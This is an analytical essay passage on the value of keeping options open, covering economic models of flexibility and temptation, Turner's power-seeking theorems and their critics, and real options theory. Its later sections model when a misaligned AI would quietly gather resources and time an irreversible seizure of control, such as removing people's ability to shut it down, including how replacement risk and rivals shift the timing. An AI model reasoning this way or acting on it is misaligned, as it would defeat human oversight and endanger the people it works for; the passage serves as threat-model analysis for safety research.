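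Ortoleva's cost of thinking also arises when a person chooses from a menu, and a person with a reserve may make that choice much later or never. Suppose a household has a one in ten chance of needing its savings, and working out how to spend them will take effort worth 2. The expected cost of thinking is 0.2, which is small if the savings would prevent a serious loss. The cost would be much higher for a resource that requires constant attention, such as a business or a portfolio of shares. Thinking aversion therefore gives people some reason not to actively manage many assets, but very little reason not to hold a large reserve that needs no attention until it is used.

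Even if thinking about a large menu in advance takes no effort, the menu may still lower the quality of the choice. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) suggests that people rely more on intuition and less on careful thought when a menu is large or its items are very similar. This is a reason to expect $q$ to fall as a resource becomes more general, though the effect is a feature of the paper's model, not a measurement.

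*Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025) adds that differences between options can guide a search. In its model, a person opens boxes at a cost to find a single prize. If all the boxes cost the same to open, adding more of them makes her less likely to start looking. She may search more when every box costs more, provided the costs differ enough for her to see where to begin. Cash in a large market is a little like a set of identical boxes because, unlike a sack of seed, it has no obvious first use.

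An agent that dislikes complexity might also fail to insure itself. In *Complexity Aversion* (2024), an agent judges each plan by its expected utility minus a penalty for complexity, and this does not give it a preference for hedging. A dislike of complicated plans is therefore a poor reason to expect a bounded agent to build up reserves against several dangers at once.

### Temptation

Another reason to want fewer options is that some of them are tempting. In Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, a person decides in the morning where to have lunch. She prefers a vegetarian meal, but she knows that at lunchtime she will crave a hamburger. She may choose a vegetarian restaurant so that the hamburger is not on the menu, which Gul and Pesendorfer call a preference for commitment. They represent the value of a menu as

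$$U(A) = \max_{x \in A}\,[u(x) + v(x)] - \max_{y \in A} v(y),$$

where $u$ measures how good each meal is in her calm morning judgement and $v$ measures how tempting it is at lunchtime.

Suppose the vegetarian meal has a $u$ of 5 and a $v$ of 0, and the hamburger has a $u$ and a $v$ of 2. A restaurant with only the vegetarian meal is worth 5 to her, and one with only hamburgers is worth 2. A restaurant with both is worth $5 - 2 = 3$, because she orders the vegetarian meal but loses 2 by resisting the hamburger. If the hamburger's $v$ were 4, she would give in and order it, and the restaurant with both would be worth no more than the one with only hamburgers.

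This person has limited self-control, but she predicts her craving exactly and chooses the restaurant that deals with it best. A poor planner might need commitment just as much but could easily fail to realize this before lunch. The model shows that options can harm an agent, but not whether a poor planner would try to limit them.

Gul and Pesendorfer assume that only the most tempting item on a menu matters, so combining two menus never produces one that is worse than both. They acknowledge that temptations might instead add up, making the combined menu worse than either. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, argue that the assumption excludes plausible and important forms of temptation, and they propose weaker conditions. This matters for general-purpose resources such as money, which offer many temptations at once. If temptations add up, having more money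 could make someone with weak self-control worse off, even if she could easily resist each purchase on its own.

Temptation can also encourage saving. *Commitment and Self-Control*, an economics paper that uses a model like Gul and Pesendorfer's, considers people who are tempted by future consumption. It finds that this temptation can remove their demand for commitment, and that the model can describe people who look too far ahead as well as short-sighted people. Someone tempted by future wealth might keep saving for longer than she would calmly judge best.

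People who are tempted to spend can also lock their resources away without reducing them. Dean's (2017) lecture slides, *Temptation and Self Control*, list among the empirical work on temptation a study by Ashraf, Karlan and Yin of a "commitment savings product" in the Philippines, which limits savers' access to their own money. Savers who use one give up flexibility to keep a reserve. An agent that wants protection from its own bad decisions may therefore want a large reserve that it cannot easily touch, which would do little to increase its power in the meantime.

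## Do the power-seeking theorems describe a preference for flexibility?

The theorems by Alex Turner and his co-authors are the best-known attempt to prove that agents with very different goals tend to seek power. They do not prove that agents prefer to keep options open, although their measure of power has nearly the same formula as an economic measure of the value of flexibility. Turner's formula averages over the goals an agent might already have, not over what the agent may come to want, as the economic formula does.

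### A menu and its best item

David Kreps's 1979 theory, which Ortoleva extended with a cost of thinking, concerns a person who chooses a menu today and an item from it later. Suppose she is booking a table for tomorrow and thinks that she is equally likely to be in either of two moods. In one mood, fish is worth 10 to her and steak 4. In the other, fish is worth 2 and steak 8. A restaurant that serves only fish is worth 6 on average, and so is one that serves only steak. A restaurant that serves both is worth 9, because she will order whatever suits her mood. In general, a menu $A$ is worth

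$$V(A) = \sum_s \mu(s)\,\max_{y \in A} u(y,s),$$

where $s$ is a possible future taste and $\mu(s)$ is its weight.

Kreps derived this formula from two conditions on how a person ranks menus. She never ranks a menu below a smaller one that it contains, and if adding some items to a menu gains her nothing, adding them to a larger menu that contains the first also gains her nothing. He proved that anyone who meets these conditions ranks menus as if she used the formula, even if she has never thought about her future tastes.

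In 2001, Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini developed Kreps's model of preference for flexibility into a theory of unforeseen contingencies, an interpretation Kreps had suggested. A traveller may pay extra for a ticket she can change, even if she cannot say what might come up. They let menus contain lotteries as well as ordinary items, and showed that a person's rankings of menus then reveal an essentially unique set of future tastes that she acts as if she expects. A larger set means she is more uncertain. They also allowed some tastes to count against a menu, which covers people who want commitment, such as Gul and Pesendorfer's diner, whose lunchtime craving makes a menu with hamburgers worse for her.

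The theory gives good support to part of the claim about bounded agents, because someone with a limited ability to predict can value flexibility without being able to list what she is preparing for. But she must sense that something may come up, which an overconfident traveller would not. The theory also puts no limit on planning, since it assumes she always picks the best item once she knows her taste.

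### Power as an average over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, model an agent that moves step by step between the states of a small world. A reward function gives each state a number, and it represents the agent's goal. Later rewards count for less, according to a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Each policy that the agent could follow from a state $s$ produces a list $f$ of how often it will visit every state, with later visits discounted. If $F(s)$ is the set of these lists, $r$ the reward function and $D$ a probability distribution over reward functions, then

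$$\mathrm{POWER}_D(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; E_{r \sim D}\Big[\max_{f \in F(s)} (f - e_s)\cdot r\Big].$$

The term $e_s$ removes the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction stops the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The rest has the same form as Kreps's formula, with lists of visits instead of items and reward functions instead of tastes.

Suppose that each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can stay where it is or move permanently to one other state has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. If it can visit the other state but must come straight back, its POWER is $(2/3 + \gamma/2)/(1+\gamma)$, or about 0.61 when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.5.

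The distribution $D$ describes an outsider's beliefs about which goal the agent will have. Turner and colleagues explain that people may not know this, perhaps because nobody has built the agent yet. The agent itself knows its reward function and plans perfectly for it, so it does not keep options open in case its tastes change. The theorems compare how many goals would lead it to each choice.

The power-seeking theorems compare actions by taking any reward function and rearranging which state gets which reward. Suppose two actions lead to separate regions, and the first region contains a copy of the second, meaning the same pattern of possible futures with the states renamed. The first action is then optimal under at least as many rearrangements as the second. A shutdown state leads nowhere, so other regions easily contain a copy of it, and most reward functions therefore make it optimal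 to avoid shutdown. This does not hold for every distribution $D$ over reward functions. If $D$ contains only a goal that rewards shutdown, the shutdown state has the most POWER.

### Three outcomes

A small example shows how the two kinds of averaging differ. One path leads to outcome A, and another leads to a choice between B and C. The agent's values for the three outcomes are independent draws between 0 and 1, as before.

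An agent that already knows these values takes the second path if B or C is the best of the three, which happens two times in three. An agent that will learn the values only after choosing a path always takes the second, because it expects 2/3 from the better of B and C but only 1/2 from A. An agent that doesn't know the values and will later choose between B and C at random expects 1/2 from either path, so it is indifferent.

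An observer should expect the agent that knows its values to take the second path 2/3 of the time, and the second path is also worth 2/3 to the agent that will learn its values later. These two figures measure different things, but they match because the chance that A is worth less than any amount $x$ is $x$.

This match makes it easy to add limited planning. Suppose that the agent will pick the better of B and C with chance $q$ and the worse one otherwise. The second path is then worth

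$$\frac{2}{3}q + \frac{1}{3}(1-q) = \frac{1+q}{3}$$

on average. This is also the chance that an agent which knows its values, and knows how often it errs, will take the second path. It is 0.67 for an agent that never errs, 0.58 for one that errs a quarter of the time, and 0.5 for one that chooses at random. Poor planning therefore weakens the tendency to take the path with more options, just as it counted against the general tool.

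Limited prediction has the opposite effect. If half of a group of agents know their values and half will learn them later, five in six will take the second path, compared with four in six if they all know. The same is true if the agents know their goals but will only later find out which outcome serves them best. The effect is small in the example. An agent that will learn later and then choose perfectly should give up at most 1/6 to keep its choice open, and one that will err a quarter of the time should give up at most 1/12.

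### An agent waiting to learn its goal

An AI agent can also be in the position of Kreps's diner. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study an assistant that does not know what its user wants and cannot learn anything about it until the user reveals the true reward function at some time $t$. They compare it to an Uber driver without a customer, who might wait wherever he can quickly pick up many likely ones.

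They prove that the assistant should choose its early policy to maximise

$$(1-\gamma)\,E\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{t}\gamma^i\,\bar R(s_i)\Big] + E\big[\gamma^{t+1}\,\mathrm{POWER}_D(s_t,\gamma)\big],$$

where $s_i$ is the state at step $i$ and $\bar R$ is the average of the reward functions that the assistant considers possible. The first part is what it expects to earn while it waits. The second is how well it will be placed to pursue whatever goal it receives. If every state has the same average reward, only POWER matters, and if every state has the same POWER, only average reward does.

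Suppose a robot must move to a hall or a garage and wait there until its owner says how much each place is worth. From the hall, it can go in one step to any of three rooms, and it can stay in any of these four places. The value of each per step is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, so the hall has an average reward of 0.5 and a POWER of 0.8, the average of the best of four draws. The garage's value is drawn uniformly between 0.2 and 1, so its average reward is 0.6. Its POWER is also 0.6, because its door locks behind the robot. With a discount rate of 0.9, and leaving out the reward for the starting place, the garage is worth a discounted average of 0.54 per step. The hall is worth $0.45 + 0.3 \times 0.9^{t+1}$ if the owner speaks at step $t$. The robot should therefore wait in the hall if she will speak by step 10, and in the garage if she will speak later. As with the botanists'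 report on the forest, keeping options open is the better choice only if the news arrives soon enough.

The three researchers show that if the owner has a constant chance $p$ of speaking at every step, the assistant can act as if it already had a fixed goal. This goal's reward at each state is $1-p$ times the average reward plus $p$ times the average value of starting there with a known goal. An assistant that expects to learn its goal soon therefore behaves as if it cared about options for their own sake.

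This work was meant to make AI systems more cautious. In one test environment, an agent can irreversibly push a crate into a corner on its way to a goal. An agent that wants to remain able to pursue other goals has a reason not to, so flexibility again means leaving something alone. But the researchers warn that maximising its own POWER may be a bad idea for an agent that shares a world with people, because the agent might stop them from correcting it. Their theorem also assumes that the assistant will plan perfectly once it knows its goal. If the assistant would use its options badly, the formula overvalues them.

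### Planners that are not optimal

In a 2022 follow-up paper, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli drop the assumption that agents act optimally. They consider any decision procedure that depends on a parameter, such as a utility function or the reward used in training. A procedure is retargetable if changing the parameter can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. In the three-outcome example, suppose that whenever a parameter value makes A more likely than the pair {B, C}, swapping the roles of A and B in that value makes the pair more likely than A, and so does swapping A and C. Each value that favours A then has two partners that favour the pair. If all these partners are different, at least twice as many values favour the pair as favour A.

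Many imperfect procedures meet this kind of condition. A satisficer, for example, accepts any outcome that is good enough. Another agent might be unable to compare all three outcomes, so it draws some at random and pursues the best of those. On average, it gets 1/2 if it considers one outcome, 2/3 if it considers two, and 3/4 if it considers all three. In every case it takes the second path two times in three, because nothing in the procedure favours A over B or C. Its limited computation lowers what it achieves without changing how often it takes the path with more options.

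The tendency can therefore persist when agents plan poorly, but this does not mean that poor planners have a stronger tendency. The agent also does not need to value options. An agent that considers one outcome at random is more likely to take the path with more options because more outcomes lie along it.

Other limits remove the tendency. An agent that always turns left out of habit is not retargetable, because changing its goal does not change what it does. An agent that sees the fork but not what lies beyond it can only guess, so it takes the second path half the time. Turner and colleagues describe a similar case in their first paper, where an agent that cares only about the next step's reward is equally likely to favour a room with many onward moves and a room with few. The effect of limited planning therefore depends on whether the agent chooses among final outcomes or among next steps.

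The result would apply to real AI systems only if training made them retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that different reward settings would train different internal goals into an agent, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change her priorities. They call this speculation. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replies that the claim goes well beyond what they have proved and needs a separate, detailed argument.

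Turner later came to doubt the focus on optimal policies. The paper on side effects already warns in a footnote that treating a reward function as an agent's goal can be misleading. Reward in training may be better understood as strengthening whatever computation led to it. A system rewarded for collecting coins might therefore learn many behaviours that earned coins without ever aiming to maximise that reward. Turner has since called it a serious error not to have listened to a critic on this point. He still thinks we can learn something interesting from the theorems about the goals that a system represents internally when it plans, but not about optimal policies for a reward function.

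Studying optimal policies is reasonable for two reasons. Some training methods provably approach the optimal policy if they run for long enough, and if a method would be dangerous at that point, we need a good explanation of why it will be safe before then. Optimal behaviour is also much easier to analyse. But this defence is least convincing for bounded agents, which may remain far from the optimum.

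### Four ways to rank power

In Tarsney's framework, which does not use rewards or discounting, an agent follows a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. Its power at any point depends on which lotteries over the outcomes it can bring about. A "random agent" maximises expected utility, with utilities drawn from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike and rules out no utility function. Such an agent almost surely does not value every outcome equally. Tarsney defines four relations between positions in the tree and proves how a random agent will choose when one position ranks strictly above another.

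| Relation | The higher position offers | A random agent chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | every lottery that the other does, and more | more often than not |
| Interiority | a range that extends the other's in every direction | almost certainly |
| Permuted inclusion | inclusion, after renaming the outcomes | at least as often as the other |
| Permuted interiority | interiority, after renaming the outcomes | more often than not |

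Money, energy and computing capacity might give an agent power in the sense of interiority, because they help with any goal it sets itself. Tarsney admits this is an idealisation. He also says real options will rarely if ever stand in either of the first two relations, since most choices close off some possibilities. In the three-outcome example, the path to B or C ranks above the path to A only by permuted inclusion, since it never leads to A.

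Gallow objects that if one defines power as the ability to pursue one's ends without cost, it is trivially worth having, as free birthday candles are. Tarsney replies that his results have consequences for what agents will risk. If one position ranks above another by interiority, any agent with goals will accept some small chance of a bad outcome to reach it. The relations also cover more specific aims such as survival. An agent that survives can usually do nothing and get whatever would have happened after its death, and it can do other things as well.

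All four relations leave many positions unranked, and Tarsney proves this is unavoidable. Suppose there are three outcomes. In one position, an agent can eliminate one outcome and get each of the others with a chance of 1/2. In the other, it can give one outcome a chance of 3/5, leaving the others with 1/5 each. An agent that values two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0 prefers the first position, which gives it 1 instead of 4/5. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 prefers the second, which gives it 3/5 instead of 1/2. We cannot say which position a random agent is more likely to choose without knowing whether most agents are easy to please, like the first agent, or hard to please, like the second. No complete ranking of positions by power can therefore predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

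Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is an exception. No position is better for an agent that maximises expected utility, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore finds instrumental convergence more predictive for agents with a good chance of such power. He expects it to predict less in a world with many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky and may require agents to give up things they value. This makes the result least useful for bounded agents, which are less likely to have a good chance of absolute power. An agent that planned badly would also benefit less from absolute power. If it picked one of its possible outcomes at random, it would do no better on average than an agent with no choice.

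More power for one agent does not always mean less for another, either. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all of whom would give way to anyone who asked for different toppings. Each of them has absolute power over the order. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not defer to each other.

### A bias against leaving things to chance

Gallow starts from an imaginary superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires we know nothing about, and asks what she would do if she were perfectly rational. For any two acts in a one-off decision, he proves that random desires are as likely to favour one as the other. With three or more acts, she is more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. He measures this by

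$$\lVert P_A \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2},$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability that she assigns to the outcome $W$ if she performs the act $A$. An act with a certain outcome scores 1, and an act with four equally likely outcomes scores 1/2.

Suppose Sia must choose between one act with a certain outcome and two acts that each have four equally likely outcomes, with no outcome shared between acts. If the values she assigns to the outcomes are drawn independently from the same bell curve, she chooses the certain act about 40 per cent of the time and each of the others about 30 per cent. An act with four possible outcomes usually mixes ones she likes with ones she dislikes, so it is less likely than the certain act to be the best or the worst of the three. The bias towards certainty is modest, and she still chooses one of the two uncertain acts about 60 per cent of the time.

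Poor prediction could make an agent less likely to seek power by this route. If it has little idea what would happen after it expanded its computing capacity or took over a company, it will see these acts as leaving much to chance. Gallow makes a similar point about Sia, who may avoid improving her own mind because she cannot tell what she would then decide to do. But this bias toward predictable acts disappears if an agent predicts the results of all its acts equally badly. The bias could even favor keeping a reserve, since a full barn makes the coming winter more predictable.

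Gallow also finds biases towards acts that allow more choices later and towards keeping one's present desires. Suppose that each day Sia can take a prize, which ends the game, or wait for a different one. If there are three prizes, she takes the first only if she likes it best, so she waits two times in three, as in the three-outcome example. The same reasoning applies to changing her desires. If she keeps them, she can later choose between two things, but if she changes them, her new desires will determine the choice.

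A bias towards more choices is different from the concern for safety that can lead a household to build up savings. Gallow imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices later, so if Sia picks a complete plan and sticks to it, she is much more likely to play.

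One reply to Gallow is that his agent, Sia, is too strange. She may have any desires, including about which act she performs, so resources are no more useful to her than anything else. An agent trained to do a job is more likely to care about results that it could reach in many ways, and resources often help it reach them. This is a good reply for practical purposes, but it assumes something about what the agent wants, and Gallow asked what follows without such an assumption.

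### Objections to counting goals

Thorstad argues that the theorems do not support the conclusion people draw from them. Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and then conjecture that agents will accumulate resources at the expense of others. According to Thorstad, the theorems are equally compatible with an agent that seeks the best position for helping humanity or saving whales. The best reply is Tarsney's argument that near-absolute power would suit almost any goal. However, his argument assumes that the agent could get such power, and it does not show that the agent would use it to harm people.

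Thorstad's most interesting objection is that the theorem counts states as separate options even when an agent has no reason to care which one it is in. Suppose that engineers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can move between but never leave. In each state, the agent might count a different sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the network outside, so the theorem implies that most goals favour going in. Engineers could then make AI safe by teaching agents about Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would value all the sheep alike, then the number of states is not a good guide to its behaviour.

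The three-outcome example has the same weakness. If C is only B under another name, the agent takes the second path half the time instead of two times in three. A defender can reply that only differences the agent cares about should count. An agent with goals in the outside world sees many different futures there and only one in Dreamland, so it will still avoid both Dreamland and shutdown. I think this reply works, but the theorem then depends on what kind of goals agents have and no longer covers most goals of every kind.

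Thorstad also complains that the theorems describe agents who are clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't. He points out that there are more ways to harm an old lady than to help her, but this does not make a decent person likely to harm her. Turner and Tadepalli's result partly answers the complaint that the agents are too simple, since it covers many ways of making decisions. On the moral point, Tarsney replies that if we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it. That is a good answer under complete ignorance, but developers are trying to give their systems decent goals, and people can already observe some of how these systems behave.

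His remaining objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, so what it would have done with rearranged values doesn't matter to it. An agent that values shutdown most will shut itself down, even if most rearrangements of its values would have led it to do something else. In setting out the theorems, Thorstad describes the probabilities over reward functions as the agent's own. If they were, the agent would have its own reason to keep options open, like Kreps's diner. But Turner and colleagues say that the probabilities can represent "our prior beliefs about the agent's reward function", and on that reading the rearrangements describe an outsider's ignorance.

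Thorstad considers this reading too, and replies that it assumes designers could easily have given the agent a radically different goal. Tarsney answers that an even chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power is more than enough to worry about, so the argument can matter even if outsiders are not completely ignorant. This is a reason for the people building an agent to be careful, but not a reason for the agent itself to want more options, however limited its foresight.

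## Would an agent that reasons about options delay an irreversible seizure?

The power-seeking theorems concern how many goals favour a choice, but they don't address when an agent would act on it. An agent might gain by seizing control of something now but gain more by waiting. Real options theory covers this kind of timing and gives an exact rule for how long an investor should wait before making an irreversible investment.

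### The investment rule

A company that builds a steel plant can recover little of its money if demand for steel falls, because other steel companies would then pay little for the plant. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, compares the chance to build with a call option, the right to buy a share at a fixed price. A company that builds gives up this option, so it should build only when the plant is worth at least the construction cost plus the value of the option.

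McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, worked out how much more that is. In the simplest version of their model, the value $V$ of a project rises and falls at random, and an investor can pay a fixed cost $I$ at any time to get it. She should invest when $V$ first reaches

$$V^* = \frac{b}{b-1}\,I.$$

The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later built a chapter of their 1994 textbook on investment under uncertainty around this rule.

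The number $b$ measures how steeply the value of the option rises with the value of the project. If the project gains 1 per cent, the option gains $b$ per cent. An unused option pays no income, so it is worth holding only if its value grows on average at the rate of interest. This condition determines $b$, which is the solution above 1 of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\, b(b-1) + (r-\delta)\,b = r.$$

Here $r$ is the interest rate, and $\delta$ is the payout rate, the yearly income the finished project would earn as a share of its value. The investor gives up this income while she waits. The volatility $\sigma$ measures how much the project's value varies at random in a year. Higher volatility makes the option worth more because the investor gains when the project's value rises but can avoid the worst falls by not investing.

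The threshold follows from two conditions. At $V^*$, the option must be worth what she would gain by investing, $V^* - I$. A small rise in the project's value from there must also add as much to the option as to the project. A 1 per cent rise adds $b$ per cent of $V^* - I$ to the option and 1 per cent of $V^*$ to the project, so $b(V^* - I) = V^*$, which rearranges to the rule.

If the interest and payout rates are both 4 per cent and the volatility is 20 per cent, the equation becomes $0.02\,b(b-1) = 0.04$, so $b$ is 2 and the investor should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. If the project costs 1 and is worth 1.5, she would gain 0.5 by investing now, but keeping the option to invest is worth 0.56. McDonald and Siegel's simulations also gave a threshold of about twice the cost under reasonable assumptions.

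The opportunity may also disappear, for example when a lease expires. If it vanishes at a constant rate of 20 per cent a year, the option has to grow 20 percentage points a year faster to be worth holding. The right-hand side of the equation rises from 0.04 to 0.24, $b$ rises to 4, and the threshold falls to 1.33 times the cost. The table gives the threshold for several cases with an interest rate of 4 per cent.

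| Payout rate | Volatility | Rate at which the opportunity vanishes | $b$ | Threshold (multiple of cost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 20% | 0 | 2.00 | 2.0 |
| 4% | 40% | 0 | 1.37 | 3.7 |
| 1% | 20% | 0 | 1.19 | 6.4 |
| 4% | 20% | 20% | 4.00 | 1.33 |
| 4% | 40% | 20% | 2.30 | 1.77 |

Pindyck points out that an investor who gave up no income by waiting would never invest, however valuable the project became. The effect of volatility, like quasi-option value, does not depend on risk aversion.

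### Buying options and using them

In the mid-1980s, oil prices fell and became harder to predict. Oil companies then paid more than ever for offshore leases and other land with oil under it, but spent less on developing their fields and produced less. Pindyck explains this with real options theory, arguing that uncertainty made the right to drill more valuable but drilling itself less attractive.

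An AI agent that wanted control of something for its own purposes would be in a similar position. Money, computing capacity and knowledge are like the leases, because the agent can use them in many ways and decide later. An open and irreversible seizure, such as removing people's ability to shut it down, is like drilling, because the agent cannot go back to cooperating afterwards. An agent that followed the investment rule would therefore gather resources quietly and put off the seizure, so people who saw no attempt could not conclude that it did not want control.

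Suppose the agent values control at 100 and carrying on as it is at 20, and ends up with nothing if it tries to take control and fails. Trying is worth 100 times the chance of success, so the agent breaks even when that chance is 20 per cent. If the chance changes unpredictably, as the agent learns more and people improve their safeguards, the agent does better to wait until it is some way above 20 per cent. With a threshold of 2.0 it would wait until the chance was 40 per cent, and with a threshold of 3.7 until it was about 75 per cent. These figures are rough, because the model lets a project's value grow without limit, while a probability cannot exceed 1.

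The payout rate corresponds to what the agent loses each year by not yet having control. An agent that can pursue its goals almost as well while people remain in charge loses little, so it should wait much longer, as in the table's row for a 1 per cent payout rate.

An agent that is worse at predicting its chances next year faces higher volatility, which makes its options worth more and gives it more reason to leave them unused. But this holds only if it knows how poor its predictions are. An agent that assumes a volatility of 20 per cent when the true figure is 40 per cent will act at a threshold of 2.0 instead of 3.7. This mistake would reduce the option's value to the agent by about 14 per cent, so it would have little incentive to correct its estimate, but the people it acted against would face an attempt much sooner.

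The comparison with leases is weakest on secrecy. An oil company can usually buy a lease openly without objection, but people may notice an AI agent gathering computing capacity and restrict it. The simple model leaves out this risk, and an agent that took it into account might gather less.

### What shortens the delay

A developer may shut down or replace an AI system at any time, so the agent's position resembles holding a lease that may expire. In the example above, a 20 per cent yearly chance of replacement lowers the threshold from 2.0 to 1.33, so the agent would attempt the seizure at a chance of success of about 27 per cent instead of 40 per cent. The risk of replacement also makes carrying on less valuable, because the agent expects to have less time. If this reduced that value from 20 to 10, the agent would attempt the seizure at 13 per cent.

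However, the threshold never falls below the value of carrying on, which the agent gives up by trying, no matter how likely replacement is. If carrying on is worth 10, the agent should never try with less than a 10 per cent chance of success. If its chance does not get that high before its developer replaces it, the agent should let the opportunity lapse, as a company does with a lease on a field that never becomes worth drilling.

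Rivals shorten the delay too. *Strategic investment under uncertainty*, a survey of models that combine real options with competition, distinguishes competitors whose arrival a firm expects from those who arrive at random. Expected competitors raise the constant cost of waiting, as a higher payout rate would, and random ones add the risk of a sudden loss.

The effect is stronger when the rivals are also choosing their moment. *Preemption Games* (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2008) studies several investors competing for one opportunity, where the first to invest takes it and the others get nothing. Suppose two investors have the same cost, and both plan to wait until the project is worth twice that. Each would do better to invest just before the other, at 1.95 times the cost, and once both see this, at 1.9 times. This continues until the project is worth little more than it costs. In the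 paper's game, investors do not know each other's costs, so they can keep some margin, but with many competitors the option to wait is worth very little.

For an AI agent, the rivals could be other AI systems with different goals, or people working on better safeguards. But competition can also lengthen the delay if going second is an advantage. An agent might prefer to let another system try first, because it would learn how people respond if that system failed.

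Long projects can also favour an early start. Suppose a company's factory needs a year of planning, which costs 10, and then a year of building, which costs 90. After the first year the company will learn whether the market is good or bad, which are equally likely. The factory is worth 300 in a good market and not worth building in a bad one. If the company plans now and drops the project in a bad market, it expects to gain $0.5 \times (300 - 90) - 10 = 95$. If it waits for the news, it opens a year late and misses sales worth 60 in a good market, so it expects to gain $0.5 \times (300 - 60 - 100) = 70$. Greater uncertainty could strengthen the case for starting now, because the good market would be better and the company would still lose only 10 in a bad one.

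Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange made this argument about long lead times in 1996, but it does not hold for every slow project. In *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*, Majd and Pindyck (1987) find that uncertainty depresses investment even more when a firm builds a project in stages and can interrupt it. An early start is worthwhile when a late one would miss something valuable and the first steps can be abandoned with little loss.

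An investment can also open up further opportunities. Nalin Kulatilaka and Enrico Perotti showed in 1998 that greater uncertainty can favour investing early if it gives the investor an advantage over competitors in a market that may grow. A company might build a small plant now because the experience will make it the cheapest producer later.

Long lead times and further opportunities mostly give an AI agent reason to gather resources earlier, and have little effect on when it would carry out the seizure. If computing capacity takes years to build up, it is worth starting early, especially if the agent could still use the capacity for something else. A small seizure that makes the next one easier is an exception. It uses up one option but creates another, so the agent has less reason to delay it than the simple rule implies.

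### Whether people learn to wait

Few people could solve the equation for $b$. Oprea, Friedman and Anderson (2009), in *Learning to wait*, tested in a laboratory whether agents with limited planning would still come close to the rule. Their working paper, *A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options* (2007), describes the design. Sixty-nine students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, each played 80 rounds for money. In every round, a student saw a fixed cost and a value that started at the cost and then moved up or down by a small percentage five times a second. She could click once to invest and earn the value minus the cost. At every step there was a small chance that the round would end, and if she had not invested by then, she earned nothing.

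The researchers divided the students into four groups, which differed in how much the value moved, how often it rose and how soon rounds tended to end. They told the students these figures, so the task tested planning, not prediction. In 56 per cent of rounds the opportunity vanished before the student invested. Counting only the other rounds would have made the students look hastier than they were, so the researchers used a statistical method from medical survival studies, in which some patients leave before the outcome is known. The table shows the average thresholds they estimated, as multiples of the cost.

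| Best threshold | Rounds 1–20 | Rounds 61–80 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.18 | 1.16 | 1.20 | 1.18 |
| 1.49 | 1.26 | 1.37 | 1.32 |
| 1.50 | 1.31 | 1.40 | 1.34 |
| 1.80 | 1.48 | 1.80 | 1.61 |

The students waited longer when they should have, but in three of the four groups they invested too early at first. Their thresholds were higher when the value made larger movements or the risk of losing the opportunity was lower, but the differences were only about two thirds as large as they should have been. With practice they moved towards the best thresholds, although the two middle groups were still about 0.1 short at the end. The last group reached the right average partly because its members' thresholds spread out, with the standard deviation rising from 0.21 in the first 20 rounds to 0.82 in the last 20.

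Oprea and colleagues explain the improvement with a simple model of learning from regret, in which a student raises her threshold after investing too early and lowers it after losing a profitable opportunity. Simulated students who learned this way ended up close to the best threshold without calculating it. The real students seemed to react more strongly to lost opportunities than to early investment, though the difference could be due to chance. This bias helped in the simulations, where students who reacted equally to both mistakes ended up further from the best threshold in three of the four groups.

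An agent with limited planning can therefore learn to wait nearly as long as it should, but it tends to act too early at first and needs many rounds with quick feedback. An AI agent considering an irreversible seizure would get at most one attempt. It might have learned from other decisions about timing during its training, but it is unclear whether it would apply those lessons to a case with such different stakes and risks.

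A fixed rule of thumb would help the agent only in some conditions. If it always waited until the value was twice the cost, it would act optimally in the first case in the volatility table and lose about 14 per cent of the option's value in the second. If the opportunity vanished at a rate of 20 per cent a year, the same rule would lose about 41 per cent, because the opportunity would often vanish before the value reached twice the cost.

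### When a misaligned AI would act

Writers on AI safety usually argue that a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with its developers' goals, would wait. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that an AI would defeat its own purpose by revealing such goals while people could still modify it or shut it down, so it would have reason to behave well until it was strong enough to stop them. Yampolskiy, in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, argues that a highly advanced AI might be immortal, so it could spend years or decades gathering resources and influence before it did anything hostile. The real-options rule supports waiting only for an agent that loses little by it and is unlikely to be replaced. On the figures used above, an agent with a 20 per cent yearly chance of replacement would survive a decade about 13 per cent of the time.

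Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, finds no value in waiting. In his model, an AI earns a reward at every step until people shut it down, which happens with a fixed probability. It can instead pay a one-off cost to take control, which always succeeds and ends the risk of shutdown. With a reward of 1 per step, a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1 per cent chance of shutdown at each step, control is worth 99 before the cost, and carrying on without it is worth about 50. If the cost is below about 49, the AI should take control immediately, because nothing in the model changes over time and waiting only adds a risk of shutdown.

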